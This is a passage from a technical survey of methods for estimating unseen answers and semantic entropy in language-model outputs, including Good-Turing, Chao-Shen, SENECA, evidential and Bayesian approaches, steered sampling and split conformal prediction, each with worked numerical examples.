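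As a result, entropy loses much of what distinguishes it from a simple count. Ten answers that split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 have a plug-in entropy of 1.23 nats, and ten that split 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 have 1.61. After the correction, the values are 1.84 and 1.80, so even their order reverses.

The formula fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then 0 and every term becomes 0/0. According to McCabe and Huang, the software library they used avoids this by counting one fewer singleton, which makes the coverage 0.1. The estimate is then 4.82 nats, compared with 2.30 for the plug-in. An entropy of 4.82 nats is equivalent to over 120 equally likely meanings.

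### From missing mass to a number of meanings

McCabe and colleagues set out to estimate how many meaning classes a model has for a question, including those not yet seen. With $k$ classes seen, they turn the Good-Turing coverage into a class count:

$$\hat S_{\text{GT}}=\frac{k}{1-f_1/n}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

For the ten-answer sample this is 5/0.8 = 6.25 classes, which suggests that about one is missing.

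The step is exact only if all classes are equally likely. In that case, having seen 80% of the probability means having seen 80% of the classes. Real answers are usually distributed unevenly, and the unseen classes tend to be the rare ones, so a given missing mass can contain many more classes than the formula suggests. In a constructed example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), fifteen answers fall into six classes with counts 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The true missing mass is 0.21, spread over 21 unseen meanings with probability 0.01 each. Good-Turing estimates the missing mass closely, at 3/15 = 0.2, but the resulting estimate of the number of classes is 7.5, when the true number is 27.

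The count also has trouble at the extremes. It is undefined when every answer is a singleton, and with no singletons it is simply the number of classes seen. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with $U_{\text{EigV}}$, the fractional class count that uses degrees of entailment between answers:

$$\hat S_{\text{hybrid}}=\begin{cases}U_{\text{EigV}} & \text{if } f_1=n\\ \max(\hat S_{\text{GT}},\,U_{\text{EigV}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

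Taking the larger of the two ensures that the estimate is never below the number of classes seen, whereas $U_{\text{EigV}}$ alone can be. The exception is the first line, where ten answers with ten different meanings give a hybrid estimate of at most ten, because $U_{\text{EigV}}$ is a sum of $n$ terms that are each at most 1. The estimate therefore adds no unseen classes when the sample suggests there are the most.

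McCabe and colleagues estimate entropy with the Chao-Shen formula, using $k/\hat S_{\text{hybrid}}$ as the coverage. If the Good-Turing count is the larger one, this undoes the earlier step and returns $1-f_1/n$. The doubtful assumption of equally likely classes then cancels out, and the result is the ordinary Chao-Shen estimate.

Any difference between the two must come from samples in which $U_{\text{EigV}}$ determines the hybrid entropy. One is a sample with ten different meanings, where the hybrid entropy is about 3.5 nats. Another is a unanimous sample where the classifier has less than full confidence that the ten answers share a class. In that case, $U_{\text{EigV}}$ might be 1.5, and the hybrid entropy would be 0.27 nats, while Chao-Shen gives 0.

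McCabe and colleagues tested these estimates on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed each estimate from ten answers and compared it with the semantic entropy of 100 answers, which they used as the reference.

For questions with many answers, discrete semantic entropy computed from ten answers must fall short of the reference, because it cannot exceed 2.30 nats, while the reference can reach $\log 100$, or 4.61. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the models. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts, BioASQ has biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, and POTATO has 131 questions with several right answers each, such as naming a piece by Beethoven.

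| Dataset | Model | Discrete semantic entropy | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Gemma-3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma-3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Mistral | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | Gemma-3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| POTATO | Mistral | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | Gemma-3 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| BioASQ | Mistral | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

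The hybrid had the lowest error for all five models on all four datasets. On BioASQ with Gemma-3, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. In square-root terms, the typical gap to the reference shrank from about 1.3 nats to 0.8, which is still more than the difference between one certain answer and two equally likely ones.

The correction can also overestimate entropy. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 gave only two different meanings in 100 answers, but both appeared among the first ten. The hybrid entropy was about ten times the reference. A similar overestimate occurs if a model gives a second answer 1% of the time and that answer turns up once in ten draws. The true entropy is 0.06 nats, but the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao-Shen estimate is 0.53.

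The reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it leaves out any meaning that 100 answers missed and should be somewhat low for questions with many rare answers. McCabe and colleagues did check that each further ten answers added little information well before they reached 100.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents SHADE, a later method that changes both halves of the hybrid. SHADE estimates the missing mass from singletons and doubletons together, which gives 0.28 instead of 0.2 on the ten-answer sample. It then combines the resulting class count with a second count taken from the network of similarities between answers. The combined count is a weighted average of the two when estimated coverage is high, and close to the larger of the two when coverage is low.

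The last step is a correction of $(k-1)/(2n)$. Pan and colleagues write that they subtract it, but their formula adds it. For the ten-answer sample the correction is 0.2, so adding it instead of subtracting it changes the result by 0.4 of a class.

The paper compares the estimated number of classes with the number found in 100 answers. From five answers, SHADE was off by 2.86 classes on average and the hybrid by 3.52. From ten answers, the usual sample size, the errors were nearly equal, at 3.01 and 3.06. Oddly, SHADE did better with eight answers (2.83) than with ten. The paper attributes this to mixing different kinds of questions, but every other method in the comparison improved from eight answers to ten.

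### Solving for the missing mass

SENECA, the method of McCabe and Huang, starts from the expected missing mass after $n$ draws, $\sum_c\pi_c(1-\pi_c)^n$, and replaces the unknown probabilities $\pi_c$ with estimates that depend on the missing mass. It does not use the number of singletons directly.

Suppose the missing mass is $m$. The seen classes then have a total probability of $1-m$, and a natural guess for each is $(1-m)\hat p_c$. If there are $\nu$ unseen classes, the simplest guess is that each has probability $m/\nu$. With these guesses, the expected missing mass is

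$$\mu(m)=(1-m)\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}\hat p_c\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_c\big)^n+m\Big(1-\frac m\nu\Big)^n$$

SENECA solves for the missing mass $m$ at which $\mu(m)=m$, so that the output equals the input. McCabe and Huang call this value self-consistent and prove that exactly one exists as long as $\nu$ stays within a certain range, which for ten answers is 1 to about 32.

For the ten-answer sample with $\nu=1$, substituting $m=0.1$ gives 0.159, so 0.1 is too low, while $m=0.2$ gives 0.154, so 0.2 is too high. The two sides are equal at about $m=0.157$, somewhat below the Good-Turing estimate of 0.2.

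The result depends heavily on $\nu$. The same counts give 0.20 for two unseen classes, 0.30 for five and 0.59 for twenty. So the method requires a separate estimate of the number of unseen classes. McCabe and Huang use one designed for small samples. Chao's much simpler formula, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, gives exactly 1 unseen class for this sample.

Even with the true number of unseen classes, the equation can give a poor estimate for a single sample. In the case where twenty unseen classes share a missing mass of 0.2, the equation with $\nu=20$ returns 0.59. But McCabe and Huang found that, over many simulated samples, supplying the true number kept the solution close to the expected missing mass.

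When all ten answers differ, SENECA gives a more sensible estimate of the missing mass than Good-Turing. With Chao's approach to counting unseen classes, capped at the upper limit for $\nu$, the estimate is about 0.79 instead of 1. For a unanimous sample it is still 0, because the equation can't detect unseen answers when the counts give no evidence of them.

SENECA estimates entropy by putting its missing mass into the Chao-Shen formula, which again gives 1.80 nats for the ten-answer sample. Even setting $\nu=20$, which more than triples the missing mass, raises the entropy estimate only to 1.83 nats. This may be why McCabe and Huang found that four ways of choosing $\nu$ led to nearly the same entropy errors.

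They tested the method on 72 simulated distributions from eight families, each with nine different numbers of classes from 2 to 50. The families included equally likely classes and several with a few common classes and many rare ones. They drew 1,000 samples of ten items from each distribution and compared the estimates with the known entropy. The ranges below cover the typical errors (root mean squared errors) for the eight families.

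| Estimate of entropy | At most ten classes | More than ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

When there were more classes than draws, SENECA had the lowest error of the eight methods tested in every family, though it led only negligibly in the most uneven one. With ten classes or fewer, it was about as good as Chao-Shen, and a method that pulls the shares towards equality sometimes did better. Users rarely know which situation applies, so it helps that SENECA does reasonably well in both. SENECA also performed best on 58 collections of tropical insects, the kind of data for which ecologists developed these methods.

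The gain for the missing mass itself is smaller. With more than ten classes, SENECA's typical error was between 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 for Good-Turing. With ten or fewer, their errors were within 0.01 of each other. An estimate of 0.2 with a typical error of 0.16 is still of little use for a single question. Ten counts probably contain too little information for a better formula to help much.

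### Mistakes in grouping

Every item in the simulations had the correct label, but the software that sorts a language model's answers by meaning makes mistakes. These mistakes affect estimates of the missing mass more than estimates of most other quantities, because the Good-Turing estimate depends only on singletons, and one wrong decision can create or remove two of them.

In the ten-answer sample, the classifier's verdict on one pair of answers can move the estimate by 0.2 in either direction. If the classifier wrongly separates the two answers in B, the number of singletons goes from two to four and the estimate doubles to 0.4. If D and E mean the same and the classifier missed this, the true number of singletons is zero and the estimate should have been 0.

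Merging answers that differ in meaning hides singletons and lowers the estimate, while splitting answers that mean the same thing, as in the BSkyB example, creates false singletons and raises the estimate.

McCabe and colleagues have some evidence on how often this happens. For some POTATO questions, a human annotator judged that all of a model's answers had the same meaning. The classifier agreed on 89% of pairs. Since every pair in these samples meant the same, the other 11% were all false splits. (The version of the classifier they used did not see the question, which may have made its task harder.)

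If the classifier split off stray answers one at a time, 11% of pairs would correspond to about 6% of answers, or roughly one false singleton in every two samples of ten answers. This would add about 0.06 to the average Good-Turing estimate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same 11% could come from a few questions where the classifier divided the answers into two large groups, which would create no singletons.

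The entropy corrections magnify such mistakes. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, so the missing mass and the entropy in the sample should both be 0. If the classifier wrongly splits off one answer, discrete semantic entropy rises to 0.33 nats and the Chao-Shen estimate to 0.53. If it splits off two answers, each into its own group, the estimates rise to 0.64 and 1.00. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false splits could make the final entropy too high, even though the plug-in formula alone tends to underestimate it. For a model that words its answers in many ways, the uncorrected entropy might even be more accurate.

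Drawing more answers reduces chance errors but not the error from false singletons. If 6% of answers are false singletons, they add 0.06 to the estimate whether there are ten answers or a hundred. The comparison with a 100-answer reference would not reveal this error, because McCabe and colleagues sorted those answers with the same classifier. Their error figures measure how well ten answers predict the number of meanings the classifier would find in a hundred, which may differ from the number a person would find.

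The usual grouping procedure can also violate an assumption of the leave-one-out argument, that each answer has a fixed class whatever else is in the sample. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing class, so an imperfect classifier can group the answers differently depending on their order. The bias is then no longer guaranteed to be at most $1/n$.

Since false singletons cause most of the error, a more careful judge could recheck only the singletons. In the ten-answer sample, that means comparing D and E with each other and with one answer each from A, B and C, which is seven pairs instead of 45. This would catch false singletons but not wrongly merged answers, so it could only lower the estimate.

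## What do token probabilities and prior beliefs add?

If a model answers "Paris" ten times in a row, a missing mass of 0.26 is still hard to rule out from the counts alone. Token probabilities can give a tighter limit. If the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.98, everything else the model might write has a total probability of 0.02, so the missing mass can't be larger than 0.02.

### One minus the sum

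Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general calculation. They add up the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample, $A$, and subtract the total from one:

$$U(x)=1-\sum_{s\in A}p(s\mid x)$$

Adding up the probabilities of the sampled strings, counting each distinct string once, and subtracting the total from 1 gives the missing mass over strings. If the probabilities match the sampling settings, this value is exact, without the chance error of the Good-Turing estimate. The calculation also works with a single answer, for which Good-Turing always gives 1.

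The end marker matters because the sum is only valid if no two strings share any probability. In the Vatican example, the two strings have probabilities 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for unseen strings. Without the end marker, "vatican" would get 0.8 instead of 0.48, because 0.8 is the probability that the answer *begins* with "vatican", which includes the 0.32 for "vatican city". The total would then be 1.12 and the missing mass −0.12.

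*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports this mistake in the code Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. The code did not store the probabilities of end markers, so the string probabilities sometimes added up to more than one. The error is easy to overlook because semantic entropy divides the string probabilities by their total anyway.

With length normalisation, the two Vatican strings total about 1.4 even when the end marker is included, so the sum is not a valid probability. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also tested a version with length normalisation and no end marker. It became much worse at detecting errors as the number of answers grew, as expected, since each new string moves the total further from a real probability.

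### Unseen strings and unreachable strings

$U$ is only an upper limit on the missing mass over meaning classes, since it includes rewordings of answers already seen. The limit can be tight for short answers but is nearly useless for long ones. A twenty-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about 0.012. Ten different answers like this cover about 12% of the probability, so $U$ is about 0.88 even if all the model's possible answers mean the same thing.

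Reasoning models are an extreme case because $U$ is practically 1 for every question if the string includes the whole reasoning trace. The probability of the final answer alone applies only to the trace that led to it.

The other limit is that Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the token probabilities after applying their sampling cut-offs, which were the same as Farquhar and colleagues' (50 tokens and 90% of cumulative probability). Without rescaling, $U$ includes strings that the sampling program cannot produce.

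Suppose a model writes a five-token answer, counting the end marker, and gives each token a probability of 0.92. The top token alone passes the 90% cut-off at every step, so the sampling program discards all the others and always writes the same answer. The true missing mass is 0. But the unscaled probabilities multiply to 0.92⁵ = 0.66, which gives a $U$ of 0.34. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one at each step fixes the problem, provided the software gives access to them. (Someone who wants to know about the model rather than the sampling program might still prefer the unscaled figure.)

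### Evidential semantic entropy

$U$ also doesn't measure uncertainty between answers already sampled. If a model answers "KRAS G12C" half the time and "KRAS G12D" the other half, $U$ is 0 as soon as the sample contains both. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines $U$ with entropy.

To illustrate the problem, they ask whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The sample contains "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". In the first scenario, "george vi" has probability 0.4 and the other four strings have 0.1 each, which leaves 0.2 for unseen strings. In the second, every probability is half as large, which leaves 0.6.

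Semantic entropy is the same in both scenarios. After merging the two spellings of George VI and dividing by the total, the probabilities are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 either way. The entropy is

$$0.625\log_2\frac{1}{0.625}+3\times0.125\log_2\frac{1}{0.125}=0.42+1.13=1.55\ \text{bits}$$

or 1.07 nats. (The example uses logarithms to base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The paper prints the value as 2, perhaps because of rounding.)

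Evidential semantic entropy is a method based on evidence theory, which extends probability theory so that probability can be assigned to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. A mass function $m$ assigns a number to each set, and the numbers add up to one. Mass on a set means that the answer lies somewhere in the set, with no information about where.

In the example there are five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anything else. "George vi", "queen elizabeth ii" and "edward viii" each refer to one of them. "Queen elizabeth" is vague, so its mass goes to the set containing both Elizabeths. $U$ goes to the set of all five, which represents total ignorance, because an unseen string could have any meaning, including one that has already come up.

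Entropy requires ordinary probabilities, so the last step divides the mass of each set equally among its members. The results are pignistic probabilities, from a Latin word for a bet:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(\theta)=\sum_{B\ni\theta}\frac{m(B)}{|B|}$$

In the first scenario, George VI gets 0.5 + 0.2/5 = 0.54. Elizabeth II gets its own 0.1, half of the 0.1 for "queen elizabeth", and a fifth of the 0.2, for a total of 0.19.

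| Possibility | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Some other Queen Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Anything else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The score now rises when more of the probability belongs to answers outside the sample, but it still describes only the model. The correct answer, George VI, is in the sample in both scenarios, so the higher score in the second does not mean the correct answer is missing.

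This treatment of vague answers also helps in cases like the BSkyB one, where it would move part of the year-only answer's probability mass to the full date.

The equal division has a large effect on the result. In the second scenario, unseen strings have a probability of 0.6, but "anything else" receives only 0.12. If all the unseen probability went to "anything else", the entropies would be 1.92 and 1.57 bits, so the scenario with more unseen probability would get the lower score. Dividing $U$ equally prevents this, but nothing in the sample shows that an equal division is right.

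The share of $U$ that goes to new meanings also shrinks as the sample becomes more varied. "Anything else" gets half of $U$ if all the answers have the same meaning, but only one eleventh if there are ten unrelated meanings. Under Good-Turing, by contrast, many different meanings are a sign that there are more to come.

The method works best where answers are short, and its tests used a prompt that asked for answers "as briefly as possible". Asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. On another trivia question, it correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light. Semantic entropy was 0 for both questions. The unseen probability was 0.202 for the wrong answer and 0.099 for the right one, so the new scores were 0.47 and 0.28 bits. These two examples are hand-picked, but they show how token probabilities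 can separate questions with identical answer counts.

In a third example, the unseen probability $U$ was 0.998. Asked which mountain's peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth, the same model answered Mount Everest instead of Chimborazo. When $U$ is this close to 1, nearly all the probability is divided equally among the possible meanings, so the score depends almost entirely on how many there are. Here it was 2.58 bits, or $\log_2 6$, the maximum for six meanings. The paper acknowledges that the method overestimates uncertainty for long answers.

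### A Bayesian belief about the answer distribution

Ciosek and colleagues treat the answer distribution itself as unknown and describe what one should believe about it after seeing the sample. Suppose first that the number of meaning classes, $K$, is known. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to assign probabilities to lists of numbers that add up to one. It has one parameter for each class, which starts at a chosen value $\alpha$ and grows by 1 whenever the class comes up. The expected probability of a class is its parameter divided by the total:

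$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(c\mid x)]=\frac{\alpha+N_c}{K\alpha+n}$$

An unseen class has $N_c=0$ but still gets some probability. With $k$ classes seen, the expected missing mass is $(K-k)\alpha/(K\alpha+n)$. Expected entropy also has an exact formula, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth curve close to the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SE}]=\psi(K\alpha+n+1)-\sum_{c}\frac{\alpha+N_c}{K\alpha+n}\,\psi(\alpha+N_c+1)$$

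For the ten-answer sample, with counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and with $\alpha=1$, these formulas give the following results.

| Assumed number of classes | Expected missing mass | Expected entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.93 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 2.76 |

The counts are the same in every row, but as with SENECA, the answer depends heavily on the assumed number of unseen classes. Under this belief, all unseen classes also have the same expected probability, about half that of a singleton when $\alpha=1$. In the earlier case where twenty unseen classes share a missing mass of 0.2, even assuming the correct number of classes would give a missing mass of 0.57 and an entropy of 2.76 nats instead of 2.28.

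### Lower bounds from token probabilities

Token probabilities can correct such a belief. A meaning class is at least as probable as all of its distinct sampled strings together, so Ciosek and colleagues require

$$\pi(c\mid x)\ \ge\sum_{s\in A,\ s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

for every class. They discard all answer distributions that violate one of these bounds and keep the relative weights of the rest, which gives a truncated Dirichlet distribution. In the first coronation scenario, the lower bounds add up to 0.8, so the unseen classes can have at most 0.2 between them. In the second scenario, they can have up to 0.6. The limit is $U$ again, but here it is only a ceiling. The counts and the prior belief determine where below it the missing mass is likely to be.

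If the strings in the ten-answer sample had a total probability of 0.8, the bounds would rule out the 0.57 in the last row of the table, no matter how many classes we assumed. The bounds help most when the model puts a lot of probability on a few strings. For example, a single answer with probability 0.99 shows that the entropy is close to 0. For long answers the bounds are tiny, and the belief depends almost entirely on the counts and the prior.

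Cut-offs in the sampling program do less harm here than in the direct calculation of $U$. Discarding unlikely tokens can only raise the probabilities of the strings that remain possible, so the unscaled probabilities are still valid lower bounds, though looser than necessary. Leaving out the end marker is worse because the bounds could then add up to more than one, in which case no answer distribution would satisfy them all.

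The expected entropy under the truncated distribution has no simple formula, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate it. They draw many random answer distributions that satisfy the bounds, weight each by its Dirichlet density and average their entropies. This takes far less computing time than asking the language model for another answer.

### How many meanings to expect

In practice $K$ is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use other questions to estimate how likely each value is. For each combination of model and dataset, they set aside 200 questions, sample 100 answers to each, and record how often each number of classes occurs. For a new question, they rule out values of $K$ smaller than the number of classes already seen and average the results over the remaining values.

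Learning this prior requires no reference answers, since meanings can be counted without knowing which is correct. But new questions must resemble the ones it was learned from. A prior learned from trivia questions would probably underestimate the number of meanings in answers to a request to name a piece by Beethoven. The prior also assigns no probability to any number of meanings larger than the largest in the 200 questions.

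The method makes limited use of the counts when it revises this prior. Suppose ten answers all have the same meaning. If the model has only one possible meaning, ten matching answers are certain. If it has two, and every split between them is equally likely beforehand, the probability of ten matching answers is 2/11, or about 0.18. A full Bayesian update would therefore shift the belief towards one meaning. Ciosek and colleagues only exclude totals smaller than the number of distinct meanings observed, which excludes nothing in this case.

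### When to stop sampling

A belief about entropy has a variance as well as an average, so it also shows how precise the estimate is. The variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{SE}]=\mathbb{E}_K\big[\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{SE}\mid K]\big]+\mathrm{Var}_K\big[\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SE}\mid K]\big]$$

The first part of the variance comes from not knowing the class probabilities, and the second from not knowing how many classes there are. For the ten-answer sample, the expected entropy is 1.54 with six classes and 1.93 with ten. If six and ten classes were equally plausible, the second part would add about 0.04 to the variance.

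Ciosek and colleagues sample one answer at a time and stop when the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A question with a highly probable answer may need only one or two samples, which leaves more samples for questions where the model's answers vary more. The rule saves samples when the entropy is clear, whether or not the answer is right, so sampling will also stop almost immediately if a model repeats a misconception with probability 0.99.

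### Looking for rare answers

The methods so far infer unseen answers from a random sample. One can also steer the model towards answers that it has not yet given. This makes rare answers more common in the sample than in the answer distribution. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each sampled string by $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the model and $q$ is its probability under the steered process. If the model would give an answer 5% of the time but steering raises this to 50%, each occurrence counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of an answer.

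The correction is only as accurate as the value of $q$, which is hard to work out unless the steering simply changes the token probabilities at each step.

**Swapping one token.** *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer et al., 2024) describes a method that starts from one complete answer and replaces the token whose replacement is most likely to change the answer's meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it.

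To find such tokens, the method gives the entailment classifier the same answer twice and calculates how each token's numerical representation would have to change for the classifier to label the pair a contradiction. It then scores every possible swap on how much the old token matters to the meaning, how well the new token moves the answer towards a contradiction, and how probable the new token is under the language model. The method averages the three scores and makes the highest-ranking swap. It keeps the text before the swap, and the language model writes a new ending. The next answer uses the next-ranked swap. On CoQA, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more meaning classes than ten ordinary answers.

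The weight of a new answer is the probability of the swapped-in token, $p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$, because the swap forces a token that the model would otherwise have chosen only sometimes, while the beginning and the ending follow the model's usual probabilities. If "Schweitzer" had a probability of 0.03 at that point, the new answer would have a weight of 0.03.

This weight is exact only if the method would have picked the same position for the swap no matter how the first answer ended. Aichberger and colleagues call this a strong assumption that needs further study. If the method would have picked that position only half the time, the correct weight could be up to twice as large. Their derivation also treats the first answer as a random draw, but in the experiments it came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable string. The weights are therefore better seen as a reasonable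 approximation than as an exact correction.

Aichberger and colleagues also estimate entropy differently from the usual method, and missing mass affects their estimate. They divide the class probabilities by their total outside the logarithm but not inside it. With plain string probabilities, this adds $-\log(1-U)$ to semantic entropy. In the coronation example, the two scenarios would score 1.87 and 2.87 bits instead of 1.55 for both. They adopted this version because it gave better results, which may be partly due to its treatment of missing mass.

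**Penalising similar answers.** Swaps move an answer away from the first one, but two later answers may still repeat each other. The method of Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, compares each new answer with all the previous ones as the model writes it. At every step it lowers the score of tokens that would lead towards a familiar meaning:

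$$\log\tilde q(y_t)=\log p(y_t)-\lambda\max_{s\in S}E(y_1\dots y_t,\,s)$$

$S$ is the set of earlier answers, and $E$ is the probability that the unfinished answer entails an earlier one, averaged with the probability that the earlier one entails it. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two tokens are equally probable before the penalty, but one would give a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With $\lambda=2$, the second token becomes about five times as likely as the first. If earlier answers to "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant" mention the distance ladder and gravitational waves, the penalty might lead the model to answer with the cosmic microwave background.

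Entailment classifiers normally compare complete sentences. Park and Cho retrained about 0.3% of their classifier's parameters on sentences cut off at random points, so that it could also judge unfinished ones. Given only one token, the classifier gave an entailment probability of about one third, the same as guessing among three labels.

The method changes every token probability in a known way, so it can calculate $q$ by rescaling the changed probabilities to add up to one at each step and then multiplying those of the tokens in the answer. Its advantage over swapping is that the weight $w_i=p(s_i)/q(s_i)$ does not depend on an assumption about which token the method would have picked. Its drawback is that the model has to finish each answer before starting the next.

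Weights also make some answers count for much less than others. Park and Cho measured this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of answers if all weights are the same. With sixteen answers, it stayed above 40% of that number, equivalent to more than six equally weighted answers. They also describe a correction meant to reduce the remaining noise, but as printed it is always zero, because it subtracts the weighted average of a quantity they have already centred on that same average.

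The final step divides the weights by their total, so the probabilities of the observed classes add up to one, as in ordinary semantic entropy. Steering may reduce the number of unseen classes, but the estimate still assigns zero probability to any that remain.

Counting singletons in a steered sample also cannot recover the missing mass, because a method designed to avoid repetition will produce many singletons even if the model has few rare answers. Calculating $U$ directly avoids this problem. A string has the same probability however one finds it, so every new string lowers $U$ by the right amount.

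**Guided search with a Bayesian belief.** *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with a belief like that of Ciosek and colleagues, including the lower bounds from string probabilities. These bounds suit steering because they hold for any string, even one that random sampling would almost never produce.

They replace the prior learned from other questions with one based on the question itself. After drawing one answer, they remove each token in turn and measure how much the meaning changes, which gives the token an importance $w_j$. They then calculate a weighted perplexity:

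$$\hat\lambda=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j\log p(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},x)}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The prior for the number of meanings is a Poisson distribution with parameter $\hat\lambda$. Its maximum is the larger of $3\hat\lambda$ and the number of meanings already seen. Even if every token in the first answer has probability 1, which makes $\hat\lambda=1$, the prior gives only a 60% chance to one meaning, 30% to two and 10% to three. The lower bounds correct this, because a string with probability 1 leaves no probability for other meanings.

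The prior can depend heavily on which answer is sampled first. Suppose only the last token of "KRAS G12C" affects the meaning, and the model writes "C" with probability 0.95 and "D" with probability 0.05. Then $\hat\lambda$ is about 1.05 if the first answer ends in "C" and 20 if it ends in "D". Unlike Ciosek and colleagues, Sun and colleagues update the prior in full as counts accumulate, which should reduce the effect of an unlikely first answer.

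For each further answer, Sun and colleagues pick an earlier answer at random, replace an important token with one of the three most probable alternatives and let the model write the rest. They weight the new answer by the probability of the new token, as Aichberger and colleagues do, and add that weight to the count of the answer's meaning class. If the new token has a probability of 0.2, the count rises by 0.2. Sun and colleagues describe the result as unbiased, but this depends on the same strong assumption about where the swap takes place.

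They then rescale the parameters of the belief so that their total grows by one with every answer. After one ordinary answer and one with a weight of 0.2, the belief is as concentrated as if it rested on two full answers instead of 1.2. Sampling stops when the variance is low enough, so the rescaling could make it stop too early.

Finding a rare answer may barely change the missing mass but greatly affect whether the sample contains the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 2% of the time. Ten random answers have a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of missing it. If a steered search then finds it, the missing mass falls by only 0.02, while $Q$, the probability that the correct answer is unsampled, falls from 1 to 0. A proper weight then reduces the answer's share back to about 0.02, the same as for a wrong answer that the model gives equally rarely.

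## How do reference answers turn samples into a guarantee?

Counts alone can't reveal a mistake that a model repeats every time. Reference answers to other questions can help, because they show how often answers with a given score are correct. Conformal prediction turns this into a guarantee about a set of answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the theory to decades of work by Vovk and collaborators.

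### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, is easiest to explain with multiple-choice questions. It starts with a score for how badly an answer fits a question, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to that option. The next step is to compute this score for the reference answer to each of $n$ calibration questions. (From here on, $n$ counts questions, not sampled answers.) If $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, with

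$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

For a new question, the answer set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the reference answers to nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.96. For an error rate of 20%, $k$ is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70, and the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. Three new questions might then come out like this:

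| Probabilities of the four options | Answer set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | first option |
| 0.48, 0.37, 0.10, 0.05 | first two options |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | empty |

The proof that such sets contain the correct answer at least 80% of the time assumes only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question would not change the statistics. This holds, for example, if someone shuffles a pile of questions and picks one as the new question.

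Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the scores of the calibration questions' reference answers, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer to the new question, which remains unknown. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes $S_{n+1}$ equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The correct answer is in the set exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest. Therefore

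$$P(\text{correct answer in set})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the same value, which is exactly 8/10 in the example. Ties can raise this value but not lower it.

The argument resembles the one behind the Good-Turing estimate, where any of ten answers could equally well have come last. Here, any of ten questions could equally well have been the new one. Because each question comes with its correct answer, the result concerns whether the model's answers are correct as well as how the model behaves.

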